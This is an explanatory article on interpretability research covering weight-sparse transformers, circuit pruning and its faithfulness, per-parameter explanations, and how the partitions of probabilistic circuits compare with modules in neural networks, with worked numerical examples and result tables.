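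After every training step, the procedure keeps the largest weights in each matrix by absolute value and sets the rest to zero. With a limit of two, a matrix holding 0.9, −0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 would become 0.9, −0.7, 0 and 0. The optimiser still computes updates for the zeroed weights, so a weight can become nonzero again if an update makes it one of the largest. The limit starts at the full size of the matrix and falls gradually, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest networks, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The procedure also sets three quarters of the activations to zero at each point where a layer reads, computes or writes.

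The networks learned to predict Python code. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks in which the network chooses between two possible next tokens, such as a single or a double quote to end a string. They then pruned the network separately for each task. A node is a single neuron, a single channel inside an attention head, or a single read from or write to the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes.

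The pruning method learns which nodes to keep, much as Csordás and colleagues learned masks for weights. Each node has an adjustable number and is kept if that number is positive. Training minimises the task loss plus a penalty for every node kept, and deleted nodes are fixed at their average activation over the training data. The abrupt switch between keeping and deleting a node has no useful gradient, so the method uses the slope of a smooth curve instead. The usual target was a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the correct token (e^−0.15).

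Gao and colleagues had tried patching in activations from a paired prompt, which made good scores much easier to reach but gave incomplete results. In one task, for example, the network has to store whether a variable is a set or a string. Both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so patching changes nothing in the parts that copy the name, and the analysis misses them.

### Two mechanistic circuits traced by hand

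The simplest mechanistic circuit closes a string with the matching quote, using 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first MLP layer, one neuron responds to any opening quote, and another gives a positive value for a double quote and a negative value for a single quote. A later attention head carries that value to the end of the string.

An attention head compares a query from the current token with a key from each available token. The better a token's key matches the query, the more weight that token's value gets in the head's output. Here the key comes from the neuron that detects quotes, the value comes from the neuron that distinguishes them, and the query is nearly constant. Suppose, for illustration, that the query is 1 and the key is 6 at the opening quote and 0 at nine other tokens. The quote gets a weight of e⁶/(e⁶ + 9), or about 98%. If the value is +1 for a double quote, −1 for a single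 quote and 0 elsewhere, the head outputs about +0.98 or −0.98, which raises the score of the matching closing quote.

To check the simplification about the query, Gao and colleagues fixed the query at a constant over all the training text, which increased the loss by 0.000026 per token. Removing the query increased the loss by 0.000147 per token, so the constant accounts for about 82% of the query's effect. The two neurons and the head's key and value channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and this task uses 9 of them. Only some of the nodes have the same meaning throughout the training data.

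Another task is to decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. A head in the network detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the tokens so far. A later head predicts two closing brackets if the average is above a threshold. If so, the network should fail on long lists. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in 40 tokens give 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 for one bracket in 10 tokens.

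Gao and colleagues found this failure in the full, unpruned network and in dense networks of similar capability. They could also make the sparse network close a flat list twice by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before it. These results are impressive because the explanation predicted errors on inputs that had not been used to find it. However, they analysed only three mechanistic circuits this closely, chosen for their apparent simplicity, and each took a researcher about a day.

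### Sixteen times smaller, at a high price

Gao and colleagues compared sparse and dense networks that predicted code equally well overall. At any given task loss, the mechanistic circuits in the sparse networks were about one sixteenth the size of those in the dense networks. Ablating only the nodes in a mechanistic circuit severely harmed performance on its task, so the nodes are necessary as well as sufficient.

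They measure size mainly by counting edges, which partly builds in the sparse network's advantage. If ten neurons in a dense network all read from the same ten channels, there are 100 edges between them. If each neuron in a sparse network reads from only two of those channels, there are 20 edges but the same number of nodes. Having fewer edges makes a diagram easier to follow, but it doesn't mean that the sparse network uses fewer nodes.

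For a network of a given total size, setting more weights to zero makes the mechanistic circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the network wider with the same number of nonzero weights improves both, but Gao and colleagues found it difficult to keep networks interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Sparse networks also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in training and in use, as dense networks of the same capability. AI chips are fast at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, which scattered nonzero weights don't form. In *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao calls weight sparsity a very straightforward way to guarantee sparse interactions, but one with a "terrible cost".

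Gao and colleagues expect that sparse networks of this kind will never match the efficiency of dense ones, so they also trained a sparse network alongside an existing dense network, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse network's channel for the type of quote and translated the change to the dense network, the dense network became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar intervention on another task had a weaker effect. They describe these results as preliminary.

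### When pruning finds the wrong mechanism

Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the work with networks trained on simple stories. He counted nodes instead of edges, which removes the built-in advantage. On two of his three tasks, the sparse networks still had smaller mechanistic circuits than the dense one. On the third, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only two of the sparse networks had smaller circuits, and the difference was less.

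He then tested the pruning method on a nonsense task: continuing a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. Pruning found about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for the ordinary task of choosing "he" or "she". The network had no reason to learn the nonsense rule, so the pruning must have created the behaviour by choosing what to delete. For example, suppose four nodes add 3, −3, 2 and −2 to the score of a word. Together they have no effect, but deleting the two negative ones raises the score by 5.

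Another of Drori's experiments used sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the right continuation is "him". In every example used for pruning, the two people had opposite genders, so matching the gender of the first name and choosing the opposite of the second name's gender worked equally well. Only the first rule also works when both people have the same gender, and the full network gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81 in those cases. Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different random starting points and kept the 77 pruned networks that reached the target loss. Many of them gave the right pronoun a probability near zero when the genders were the same, so the rule they had isolated doesn't explain the full network's behaviour.

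Some nodes also had a different meaning in the pruned network than in the original. In one case, pruning had removed everything that directed an attention head to the name, and the remaining nodes produced the right answer by another method.

Drori blames the pruning and draws no conclusion about sparse training. His evidence against the mechanistic circuits of Gao and colleagues is indirect, since he studied different networks and set deleted nodes to zero. He chose zero because it gave smaller circuits. He now thinks setting the nodes to their averages might have been more faithful, although this required about 100 nodes for the simple pronoun task. The experiments show that small size and low loss are not enough to make a circuit faithful, even when the network is sparse and the explanation looks sensible. The hand-traced account of brackets is more convincing because it correctly predicted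 how the unpruned network would fail.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their mechanistic circuits do not meet the standard of causal scrubbing, which requires that activations with the same claimed meaning be interchangeable and that supposedly irrelevant nodes can take any of their normal values without harming performance. Fixing those nodes at their averages is a weaker test. A comment on Drori's post proposes ablating random or deliberately unfavourable subsets of the nodes outside a mechanistic circuit, so that pruning can't rely on one convenient combination of deletions.

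### Explaining one weight at a time

A mechanistic circuit explains what a weight contributes to one task, but the same weight may serve other tasks. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether a short description can cover all the text on which a weight matters. They set a weight to zero, found the tokens where the network's predictions changed most, and gave the passages containing them to a language model. The language model wrote up to 100 candidate descriptions as small programs, such as one that checks whether the current token is "import" or "from".

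To score a description, they restore the weight only where the description applies and measure the share of the damage this repairs, r. They also restore it only where the description does not apply and measure the share this repairs, v, which should be close to zero. The score is the smaller of r and 1 − v, so a description with r = 90% and v = 5% scores 0.9. To pass, a description must score at least 0.75 and apply to no more than half of all tokens. For one weight in the network from Gao and colleagues, the "import" or "from" description had r = 100% and v = 0%.

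These are the shares of sampled nonzero weights that passed:

| Network | Same text | New text | Robust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The last column counts only cases with a reliably high average over ten further pieces of text. Drori's two networks are the best comparison because they have the same architecture and training text. The robust rate is about six times as high in the sparse network as in the dense one. Most of the dense networks' apparent successes depended on the particular text used for scoring. According to the abstract, 12 to 31% of a sparse network's weights have a description, but this range matches none of the columns.

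The ranking of the four networks is more reliable than the percentages. Changing the language model that wrote the descriptions moved the percentages by up to about 30 points but did not change the ranking. The dense networks also had very few weights whose removal made much difference, so there was less to explain about each one.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim conclude that most parameters in the sparse networks have an explanation, but this includes the weights that are zero. By the robust test, at least 85% of the weights that do anything have no explanation. Some of these may follow rules that the programs can't easily express, such as a rule that depends on whether a phrase refers to a person. Even a successful description covers only when a weight matters, such as at the word "import", and not what it does there.

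### Making an existing network sparse

Training a sparse network from scratch takes a lot of compute and doesn't explain existing networks. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) starts with a trained dense network and approximates a weight matrix W as a product AB, where A and B are both mostly zeros. Each column of A and the matching row of B define a unit that reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. A unit with three inputs and three outputs has only six weights but contributes to nine entries of W. Researchers can ablate each unit as a whole.

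The method chooses A and B so that AB gives nearly the same outputs as W on typical activations. To find a mechanistic circuit, it ranks the units by their estimated effect on a task and keeps the top ones, holding the others at their averages. Sufficiency is the share of the full replacement's task score that remains. Necessity is the drop in that score when only the top units are ablated. If the full replacement scores 4, the top units alone score 3 and the other units alone score 1, then sufficiency is 75% and necessity is a drop of 3.

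Yan and colleagues first replaced a single matrix in GPT-2 Small and in several Qwen models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. At similar accuracy, their units reached the same sufficiency and necessity as transcoders with fewer edges, and fitting them took less than 1% as much data. Exact factorisations of the same matrix with dense factors needed more edges, so the advantage comes from the sparse connections. However, they replaced only one matrix, so the result explains only one step of the model's computation.

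They also replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small. After some further training of the nonzero weights, the loss was 3.44, compared with 3.45 for a sparse network they had trained from scratch. The conversion used 20.6 million tokens, not counting GPT-2's original training, while training from scratch used 2.9 billion. The converted network passed the ablation test on all four tasks, but on two of them, ablating the selected parts of the network trained from scratch had almost no effect or improved the score.

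This does not show that conversion is better than the training used by Gao and colleagues. The comparison network had no limit on its activations, and only about 68% of its weights were zero, versus 99.9% in the sparsest networks of Gao and colleagues. There is little evidence so far that people can understand the units. Yan and colleagues inspected six highly ranked units from a task that compares numbers and found that four seemed related to numbers, quantities or measurements. They warn against treating every unit as independent or as having a single meaning.

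### Several explanations of the same behaviour

A network may have several equally good faithful explanations. Hu and colleagues cite Leask and colleagues (2025) for the finding that the features of sparse autoencoders are not the only way to divide up a network's activity. The example of three features in two neurons shows how this can happen. When the first two features are both present, the activation is (0.5, 0.87), which also has length 1. Describing it as two features takes a total activation of 2. A sparse autoencoder with a spare unit could give the combination its own feature, with an activation of 1 and half the penalty. Whether the combination counts as two features or one then depends on the size of the autoencoder and how often the two features occur together.

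Mechanistic circuits have the same problem. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) cites Méloux and colleagues (2025) for a many-to-many relationship between algorithms and mechanistic circuits. One algorithm can fit several subgraphs of a network, as with the two interchangeable heads, and one subgraph can fit several algorithms.

To illustrate the latter, suppose a network outputs 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs, x and y, is 1. Its first neuron computes x + y, its second computes x + y − 1, or 0 if that is negative, and the output is the first minus twice the second. One explanation is that the network counts the ones and subtracts 2 if both inputs are 1. Another is that it computes whether at least one input is 1, which is the first neuron minus the second, and subtracts 1 if both are. The two explanations describe the same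 arithmetic, so they agree for every input. Ablating the second neuron doesn't distinguish them either, since both then imply an output of 2 when x and y are both 1.

Different networks can also solve the same task in different ways. Sun and Toneva cite earlier studies that found that GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium use the same circuit to complete sentences like the one about John and Mary, while the Pythia models consistently use another. They developed a way to test whether two networks share an explanation without knowing what the explanation is. The test alters parts of each network that are irrelevant to the task and compares the internal activations of the altered and original networks. The score is 1 if an altered network is as likely to resemble the other network as its own original, and 0 if it always resembles its own original more. The average score was 0.13 between the GPT-2 and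 Pythia families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them.

Sun and Toneva hope that when a small network and a large one share an explanation, researchers can study the small one and apply the result to the large one. The test still depends on correctly identifying the irrelevant parts. If a mechanistic circuit is incomplete, some of the altered parts may matter.

A claim about a network's overall algorithm may hold despite non-uniqueness, even if a claim about a particular feature or head does not. Hu and colleagues cite work in which separately trained sparse autoencoders had unstable individual features but occupied reproducible subspaces. They also cite work in which the overall algorithm stayed fairly constant during training and across model sizes, even when different components carried it out.

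### Whether a short explanation exists

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott make a more general criticism in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They argue that large models are complex systems, and they doubt that anyone can compress billions of weights into an account that is both accurate and short enough for a person to understand. They would rather work top-down, starting with representations spread over many neurons, than build an explanation from small parts.

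Gao and colleagues, writing later the same year, similarly allow that capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". Even on optimistic assumptions, they expect the mechanistic circuits for complex behaviour to be very large, and people might need automated tools to interpret them. But they think the work can still be useful without fully explaining a large model. They propose building interpretable models up to the level of GPT-3 and looking for mechanisms that recur in larger ones. They also propose using bridges to study only a narrow but important kind of behaviour, such as deception.

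The bracket experiment gives their position some support, because a mechanism found in a small sparse network also predicted a failure in dense networks. It does not address Hendrycks and Hiscott's doubts, which are about much larger models and more complicated behaviour. Hu and colleagues think the right level of explanation must be determined empirically for each behaviour. On that view, a few neurons may be enough to explain how a network closes a string, while other behaviours may only make sense as patterns across many neurons.

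## Enforced partitions and discovered modules compared

Decomposability guarantees something narrower than modularity in neural networks. A module in a neural network is a part that serves one function and that a researcher can disable with little effect on other functions. The partition of a probabilistic circuit exists before training and anyone can check it, but the disjoint-scope rule doesn't restrict which functions a part serves or what happens when someone disables it. In some circuits, decomposability does limit how strongly the separated variables can depend on each other.

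### Variables, functions and weights

| | Partition in a probabilistic circuit | Module in a trained neural network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What it divides | The observed variables | Neurons, weights or directions in activation space, by function |
| How one finds it | By reading the graph | By searching, then testing with ablation |
| Whether it is exact | Yes | Only to a degree |
| Which inputs it covers | All possible inputs | The inputs used in the tests |
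| Whether parts overlap | Inputs of one product share no nodes, but different products may | Usually to some extent |

*Clustering Units in Neural Networks* calls the definition and measurement of modularity an open problem, and distinguishes two ways to decide whether units have similar functions. The "upstream" way compares how the units respond to changes in the input, and the "downstream" way compares how changes in the units affect the output. A node's scope gives limited upstream information, since it lists the variables that can affect the node but doesn't describe their effect. It gives no information about the node's influence on the output. In the circuit for Darwiche's table, the distribution that gives B a probability of 0.1 has no influence when A is false, because the other factor in its product is then zero.

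A probabilistic circuit's partition stays the same no matter how training changes the weights, but modules in a neural network are separate only to some degree. *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks* (2025) states that researchers can interpret modules in isolation only if the modules interact very little. Researchers have to decide how much interaction is acceptable, and an ablation test supports that decision only for the inputs tested.

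Both kinds of model can reuse parts. In the earlier three-variable example, a single distribution over C applied to both values of B when A was false, so changing it would affect both cases.

### Many nodes over the same variables

A single position in a variable tree can have a very long list of distributions. In *Latent State Utilization in Probabilistic Circuits*, Shao and Liu (2026) trained circuits on small colour images with up to 2,048 components at each position. One component might give high probability to blue sky in a block of pixels and another to fur, but both would have the same block as their scope.

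Disjoint scopes therefore don't guarantee that nodes and functions match one to one. In the earlier mixture of X and Y, two distributions have the scope {X}, one giving X = 1 a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1. Neither accounts for X and Y agreeing in 82% of cases, which depends on both distributions over X, both over Y and the weights that combine them.

Training also changes what the nodes do while the partition stays fixed. Shao and Liu followed one group of 256 components, all with the same scope, and recorded which was most probable for each of about 25,000 images. The most probable component was the same after 400 updates as after 50 for only 23% of the images, and the same after 800 updates as after 400 for 48%. Training therefore produces a component's role, as it does a neuron's.

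### A limit on shared information

When every top-level product splits the variables into the same groups, decomposability limits how much information one group can carry about another. Information theory measures this in bits. The entropy of a variable Z, written H(Z), is the average of −log₂ p(z), so a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. The mutual information I(A; B) is the average amount by which learning B reduces uncertainty about A, and it is zero exactly when A and B are independent.

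Suppose a circuit's distribution is a sum of K products over one fixed split into A and B:

p(a, b) = w₁ p₁(a) q₁(b) + … + w_K p_K(a) q_K(b).

Let Z be the hidden choice of component. Then

I(A; B) ≤ I(A; B, Z) = I(A; Z) + I(A; B | Z) = I(A; Z) ≤ H(Z) ≤ log₂ K.

The first inequality holds because B and Z together give at least as much information about A as B alone. The term I(A; B | Z) is the dependence that remains once the component is known, and decomposability makes it zero. The information A gives about Z is at most the entropy H(Z), which is at most log₂ K bits because Z has K values. Shao and Liu, who give this bound, note that a mixture reaches it when all the weights are equal and A and B each identify the component on their own.

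The circuit for four-bit strings with an even number of ones meets both conditions. It has two equally weighted components, and the parity of either pair of bits identifies the component, so the two pairs share exactly 1 bit of information. Counting the values gives the same result, since each pair has four equally likely values (2 bits of entropy) and the whole string has eight (3 bits), and 2 + 2 − 3 = 1.

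The mixture of X and Y also has two equally weighted components, but its mutual information is only

0.82 × log₂(0.41/0.25) + 0.18 × log₂(0.09/0.25) ≈ 0.32 bits.

Shao and Liu give a formula that accounts for the rest of the 1 bit. About 0.26 bits is uncertainty about the component that remains when X and Y are both known, mostly from cases where they differ. X and Y each provide another 0.21 bits of information about the component that the other does not. Subtracting all three amounts from 1 bit leaves 0.32 bits.

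The interaction can matter even when the limit is low. In the parity example, the single bit shared by the two pairs rules out half of all possible strings.

### How much of the limit training uses

The same bound applies lower in a variable tree whenever a hidden variable with K values separates the variables below it from the others. Shao and Liu measured the mutual information across 563 such partitions in circuits trained on 16-by-16 crops of photographs, with 768 variables each. Every doubling of K raises the limit by 1 bit, but between K = 16 and K = 2,048 the average mutual information rose by only 0.23 bits per doubling. At K = 2,048 it reached 3.62 bits, compared with a limit of 11. A separate neural network estimated that the two sides share at least 8.37 bits on average in the photographs themselves.

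The number of components therefore doesn't explain the shortfall. Shao and Liu suspect that training is the cause, and they prove that it can fail completely in one case. If all components start with equal weights and identical parameters, the standard methods update them identically, so they never diverge. The mixture then behaves like a single component, and A and B stay independent. This holds only for exact arithmetic; on real hardware, rounding errors made the components diverge, and circuits that started this way fit only slightly worse than circuits with a random start. The fixed tree may also contribute to the shortfall, since the bound treats each partition separately and doesn't show that one circuit could reach all 563 limits at once.

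### When components split the variables differently

The bound fails if the components don't all respect the split between A and B. Let X1 and X2 be independent fair coins. Half the time, X3 copies X1 and X4 copies X2; otherwise, X3 copies X2 and X4 copies X1. A decomposable circuit for this distribution needs only two products at the top, one over {X1, X3} and {X2, X4}, and one over {X1, X4} and {X2, X3}.

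Now let A be {X1, X2} and B be {X3, X4}. B has 2 bits of entropy. If X1 and X2 are equal, A determines B completely. If they differ, two arrangements of B are equally likely, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. The average uncertainty is half a bit, so A and B share 1.5 bits, more than the bound of log₂ 2 = 1 bit. The derivation doesn't apply here because A determines B exactly once the component is known, so I(A; B | Z) is no longer zero. In general, the bound is log₂ K plus the average dependence inside the components, and decomposability doesn't limit that dependence for splits the products don't make. With ten copied pairs, a single product of ten factors has 10 bits of mutual information between the originals and the copies.

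Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) use a related measure called separation rank in *The Expressivity Boundary of Probabilistic Circuits*. A function's separation rank is the smallest number of products g(A) × h(B) that add up to it, so a sum of K products over the split has a rank of at most K. They prove that circuits with a fixed variable tree can reach a very high rank, comparable to a transformer's, but only across certain partitions that fit the tree.

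To see what a poor fit costs, they generated sequences in which tokens copied either nearby or distant tokens. They then trained two circuits that differed only in how they arranged the variables in the tree. These are the losses per token, where lower is better:

| Data | Circuit arranged for nearby copying | Circuit arranged for distant copying | Transformer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nearby copying | 3.158 | 6.283 | 3.018 |
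| Distant copying | 6.297 | 3.144 | 3.018 |

Both trees satisfy decomposability, but the circuit's loss comes close to the transformer's only with the right tree. The wrong tree adds about 3.1 to the loss, so the circuit typically gives the correct token about one twenty-third of the probability it would with the right tree.

Zhao and colleagues also joined circuits with different trees under one sum node, as in the example of the four coins. On data that mixed the two kinds of copying, this reduced the loss from 6.22 for the best single tree to 5.43, provided that they first trained the parts separately. It made no difference on a standard collection of English text and gave a smaller gain on a second text dataset. Mixing splits removes the simple limit on interaction, and so far the benefit has appeared mainly on artificial data.

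### Nearly decomposable systems

A much older idea of modularity comes from the economist Herbert Simon's 1962 essay *The Architecture of Complexity*. Simon calls a system decomposable if its subsystems barely interact, like the molecules of a thin gas, and nearly decomposable if their interactions are weak but not negligible. Each part of a nearly decomposable system behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends on them only in an aggregate way in the long run.

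His example is a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. After a few hours, the cubicles in each room have nearly the same temperature, but the rooms still differ, and the whole building takes days to even out. During that time, one thermometer per room is enough to describe the building's temperatures, because the details inside one room no longer affect the next.

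Simon illustrates this with a table of heat flows for eight cubicles in three rooms. The flow rate is 100 between adjacent cubicles in the same room and 1 or 2 between cubicles on opposite sides of a room's wall. By the measure that Filan and colleagues applied to neural networks, about 3% of a room's total connection strength leads out of it on average. In their pruned networks the figure was about 70%. The networks had ten groups instead of three, which raises the figure somewhat, but the groups were clearly far less separated than Simon's rooms.

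Simon also argues that nearly decomposable systems are common in nature because complex things form much faster when they are assembled from smaller parts that are already stable. Ordinary training adjusts all of a network's weights together, without first assembling stable parts, so his explanation gives little reason to expect trained networks to be nearly decomposable.

When all the products in a probabilistic circuit use the same split, B affects the prediction for A only through the probabilities of the K components. Simon's systems are similar, except that this kind of summary is exact in the circuit, while a room's average temperature only approximately captures its effect on another room. In the mixture of X and Y, learning that Y = 1 raises the probability of the first component to 0.9, which is all one needs to predict X: 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

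But decomposability doesn't require the interaction between parts to be weak, or even weaker than the interaction inside them. In the earlier example where X3 always copies X1 and X4 always copies X2, a circuit may separate {X1, X2} from {X3, X4}. The variables on each side are independent of one another, but the two sides share 2 bits, so all of the dependence is between the parts. This pattern is the reverse of a nearly decomposable system, yet the circuit still obeys the disjoint-scope rule.

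Simon thought near-decomposability helps people understand complex systems, but he left open how far the world really has this structure and how far people overlook whatever lacks it. The same doubt applies to searches for modules in neural networks, because a clustering algorithm returns groups even when the network has no natural ones.

### Ablating a probabilistic circuit

Peharz regards probabilistic circuits as constrained neural networks, so one can also test them by ablation. Replacing both distributions over X in the mixture with the constant 1 removes X from the model and leaves the probability of Y at exactly 0.5. Removing Y in the same way leaves the marginal distribution of X unchanged. This is a perfect double dissociation between modelling X and modelling Y, and every smooth and decomposable circuit has one for each pair of variables. Either ablation also leaves the circuit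 unable to predict one variable from the other.

This guarantee doesn't extend to individual nodes. Suppose someone ablates only the node that gives X = 1 a probability of 0.9, setting its output to zero. The first product is then always zero, so only the second component is left after rescaling. The probability that Y = 1 falls from 0.5 to 0.1, even though the ablated node's scope doesn't include Y. If the node's output is instead replaced with its average, 0.5, the first component keeps its weight and the probability that Y = 1 stays at 0.5. As in ordinary neural networks, the result depends on what replaces the ablated part. The guarantee covers the removal of a whole variable by one particular method, and it doesn't make each node a module.

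### Neural networks with separate inputs

Leaving out connections can also give the neurons of an ordinary network disjoint scopes. If one subnetwork takes only a as input, another takes only b, and the output is f(a) + g(b), then changing a has the same effect on the output whatever b is. This separation is exact, holds for every input and remains throughout training, like the partition in a probabilistic circuit.

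Even when subnetworks have disjoint scopes, their effects can easily stop being independent further up in the network. If the final neuron replaces negative values of f(a) + g(b) with zero, raising f(a) from 1 to 2 changes nothing when g(b) is −3, but raises the output by 1 when g(b) is 0. The number of connections between subnetworks also limits their interaction less tightly than the number of components does in a mixture. A single activation stored with 16 bits can take up to 65,536 values, so one connection can carry up to 16 bits of information. A mixture over a fixed split would need at least 65,536 components to allow for 16 bits of mutual information.

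Zhao and colleagues tested a related restriction by forcing transformers to combine tokens according to a fixed tree. On the data with both kinds of copying, the loss rose from 3.08 to 3.15 with one tree and to 3.31 with another. On English text it rose only from 3.82 to 3.83 and 3.87. They conclude that fixed routing hurts performance in any kind of model, but the evidence is rather weak, since the 3.31 figure varied by about 0.46 between runs.

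Zhao and colleagues also found a disadvantage of probabilistic circuits that has little to do with partitions. A circuit predicts the next token with a weighted average of a limited number of distributions, which makes it hard to be very confident about many different tokens. A transformer computes unrestricted scores and converts them to probabilities at the end. The researchers gave this kind of output to a hidden Markov model, a simple probabilistic circuit for sequences. The modified model improved on all three datasets and roughly matched a two-layer transformer on one. Part of the gap between circuits and transformers therefore comes from how they produce their output.

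### Probabilistic neural circuits

Zuidberg Dos Martires (2024), in *Probabilistic Neural Circuits*, relaxes the independence itself. These models keep the sums, the products and the disjoint scopes, but put the variables in order and let a neural network set the weights of each sum node from the parts of the circuit that cover earlier variables. For two variables with X first, the distribution is

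p(x, y) = p(x) × [ω₁(x) p₁(y) + ω₂(x) p₂(y)],

where ω₁(x) and ω₂(x) add up to 1 for every x.

To reproduce the mixture of X and Y, let X = 1 have probability 0.5, and let p₁ and p₂ give Y = 1 probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If the weights are 0.9 and 0.1 when X = 1, and 0.1 and 0.9 when X = 0, the probability that both variables equal 1 is 0.5 × (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.41, as before. The circuit now has one product at the top. X and Y still have 0.32 bits of mutual information because the weights on the Y side depend on X, whereas in an ordinary probabilistic circuit a single product at the top would make them independent.

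However, some marginals become hard to compute. To find the probability of X, one can still replace the distributions over Y with 1, because the weights add up to 1 for any x and the bracket then equals 1. To find the probability of Y, one can't replace the distribution over X with 1, because the weights depend on the value of X. One has to try both values and average the results, which gives 0.5 × 0.82 + 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.5. With twenty earlier binary variables, this could take more than a million evaluations. In an image ordered roughly from top to bottom, it is therefore easy to ignore the lower half and compute the probability of the upper half, but not the other way round.

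In return, the models fit images much better. Zuidberg Dos Martires compared three models with the same partitions and 12 components at each position. The second, a quotient circuit, also lets the weights depend on earlier variables but computes them with a more restrictive formula. The scores are the average number of bits needed to encode each pixel, so lower is better:

| Dataset | Probabilistic circuit | Quotient circuit | Probabilistic neural circuit | Best decomposable circuit from earlier work |
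| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits | 1.32 | 1.20 | 0.87 | 1.14 |
| Pictures of clothing | 3.66 | 3.47 | 2.51 | 3.27 |

The improvement from 1.32 to 0.87 bits per pixel saves about 350 bits on a 784-pixel digit. Most of this saving comes from the flexibility of the neural network that sets the weights, and only some from giving up independence. The quotient circuit gives up the same marginals but gains much less, and it does worse than the best ordinary circuit, which has a better structure and more than twice as many parameters.

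The advantage didn't carry over to classification. Probabilistic neural circuits labelled 98.04% of the test digits correctly, slightly fewer than the 98.29% reported for circuits with random partitions. The probabilistic neural circuits had classified every training digit correctly, so Zuidberg Dos Martires suspects they overfit.

Relaxing the independence also changes what a scope means. In a probabilistic neural circuit, a node's scope still lists the variables whose distribution it represents, but other variables can now affect that distribution. In the small example, the sum node over Y has the scope {Y}, yet it gives Y = 1 a probability of 0.82 or 0.18 depending on X. With two variables, one can write down both cases. In an image model, a neural network computes the weights from many earlier parts of the circuit, and finding out how those parts affect a node requires studying that network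 as one would any other neural network.

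## Whether a guaranteed partition helps a person understand

In an ordinary probabilistic circuit, unlike a probabilistic neural circuit, a node's scope lists every variable that can affect its output. This suggests an argument that such circuits are easier to understand than neural networks:

1. Each part of the circuit concerns only a few variables.
2. Each part is a probability distribution that a person can read by itself.
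3. The parts combine by two known rules, multiplication and weighted averaging.
4. Someone who understands the parts and the rules therefore understands the whole circuit.

All four statements are true of the small circuit for Darwiche's table, but only the one about the rules is true of every circuit. The other three depend on the circuit's size, what its hidden choices correspond to, and whether its variables have names the reader understands.

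### Few variables, many distributions

In *Visualizing and understanding Sum-Product Networks* (2016), Vergari, Di Mauro and Esposito trained circuits on five sets of small black-and-white images, using a version of LearnSPN that always splits the rows or variables into two groups. In the circuits whose scopes they plotted, at least 80% of the nodes covered three pixels or fewer.

Most of these nodes are input distributions, though, which cover a single pixel by construction. The largest circuit, trained on handwritten digits, has 784 variables and 198,573 connections. It is a tree, so it has one more node than connections, or 198,574. Of these, 31,420 are sums or products, and the other 167,154 (84%) are input distributions, an average of 213 per pixel. (The published table misprints the number of input distributions, but it can be calculated from the other columns.) To learn how the circuit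 treats one pixel, a person has to read all of that pixel's distributions and find out when each applies.

The nodes near the root represent the large-scale structure of the images, and each can cover hundreds of pixels. Vergari and colleagues also found that nodes at the same depth often had scopes of very different sizes, so a person cannot read the circuit layer by layer from small details to larger patterns.

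### Pictures of inner nodes

To see what the larger nodes represent, Vergari and colleagues plotted the most probable values of the variables in a node's scope. They used a common approximation because finding these values exactly is hard. It replaces each sum with its largest weighted input and follows that input down the graph. In the pictures, pixels in the node's scope are black or white and all others are red. They chose nine nodes at random from each of three ranges of scope size, in circuits for letters, silhouettes and digits.

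Nodes with small scopes looked like blobs of pixels, those with medium scopes like pieces of an outline, and those with large scopes like whole shapes with some background. The scopes themselves often had the shape of a recognisable part, even though the learning algorithm had no information about which pixels were neighbours. This did not hold for scopes that covered almost the whole image.

These pictures are good evidence that a learned partition can mean something to a person. Random partitions, which can model such images about as well, would not group pixels into recognisable parts. But a picture shows only the most probable pattern, not how probable it is. Suppose a node treats ten pixels as independent, each black with probability 0.6. Its picture shows ten black pixels, although the probability of that pattern is only about 0.6%. If each pixel is instead black with probability 0.99,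 the picture is the same but the pattern's probability is about 90%.

Vergari and colleagues also note that smaller circuits show the hierarchy of parts less well. Their smallest circuit for silhouettes has 32 sums and products, few enough for a person to look at every one, but the circuit with the clearest parts for the same images has 5,466.

They also trained a linear classifier on the outputs of the sum and product nodes. With their largest digit circuit, it labelled 97.6% of the test images correctly, compared with 90.6% when it used the raw pixels. The nodes therefore carry useful information about the digits, although the circuit learned without labels. A classifier can use this information even if nobody can describe what a node represents.

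### Replacing hidden contexts with rules

To use a node's distribution, a reader needs to know when it applies. Most nodes describe the data only in a context set by hidden choices, the sum-node variables that Peharz and colleagues defined. Knowing that X = 1 has probability 0.9 in the first component of the earlier mixture doesn't much help a reader who can't tell which cases belong to that component. How common the context is also matters. If three choices, each with weight 0.1, lead to a node, it describes one case in a thousand.

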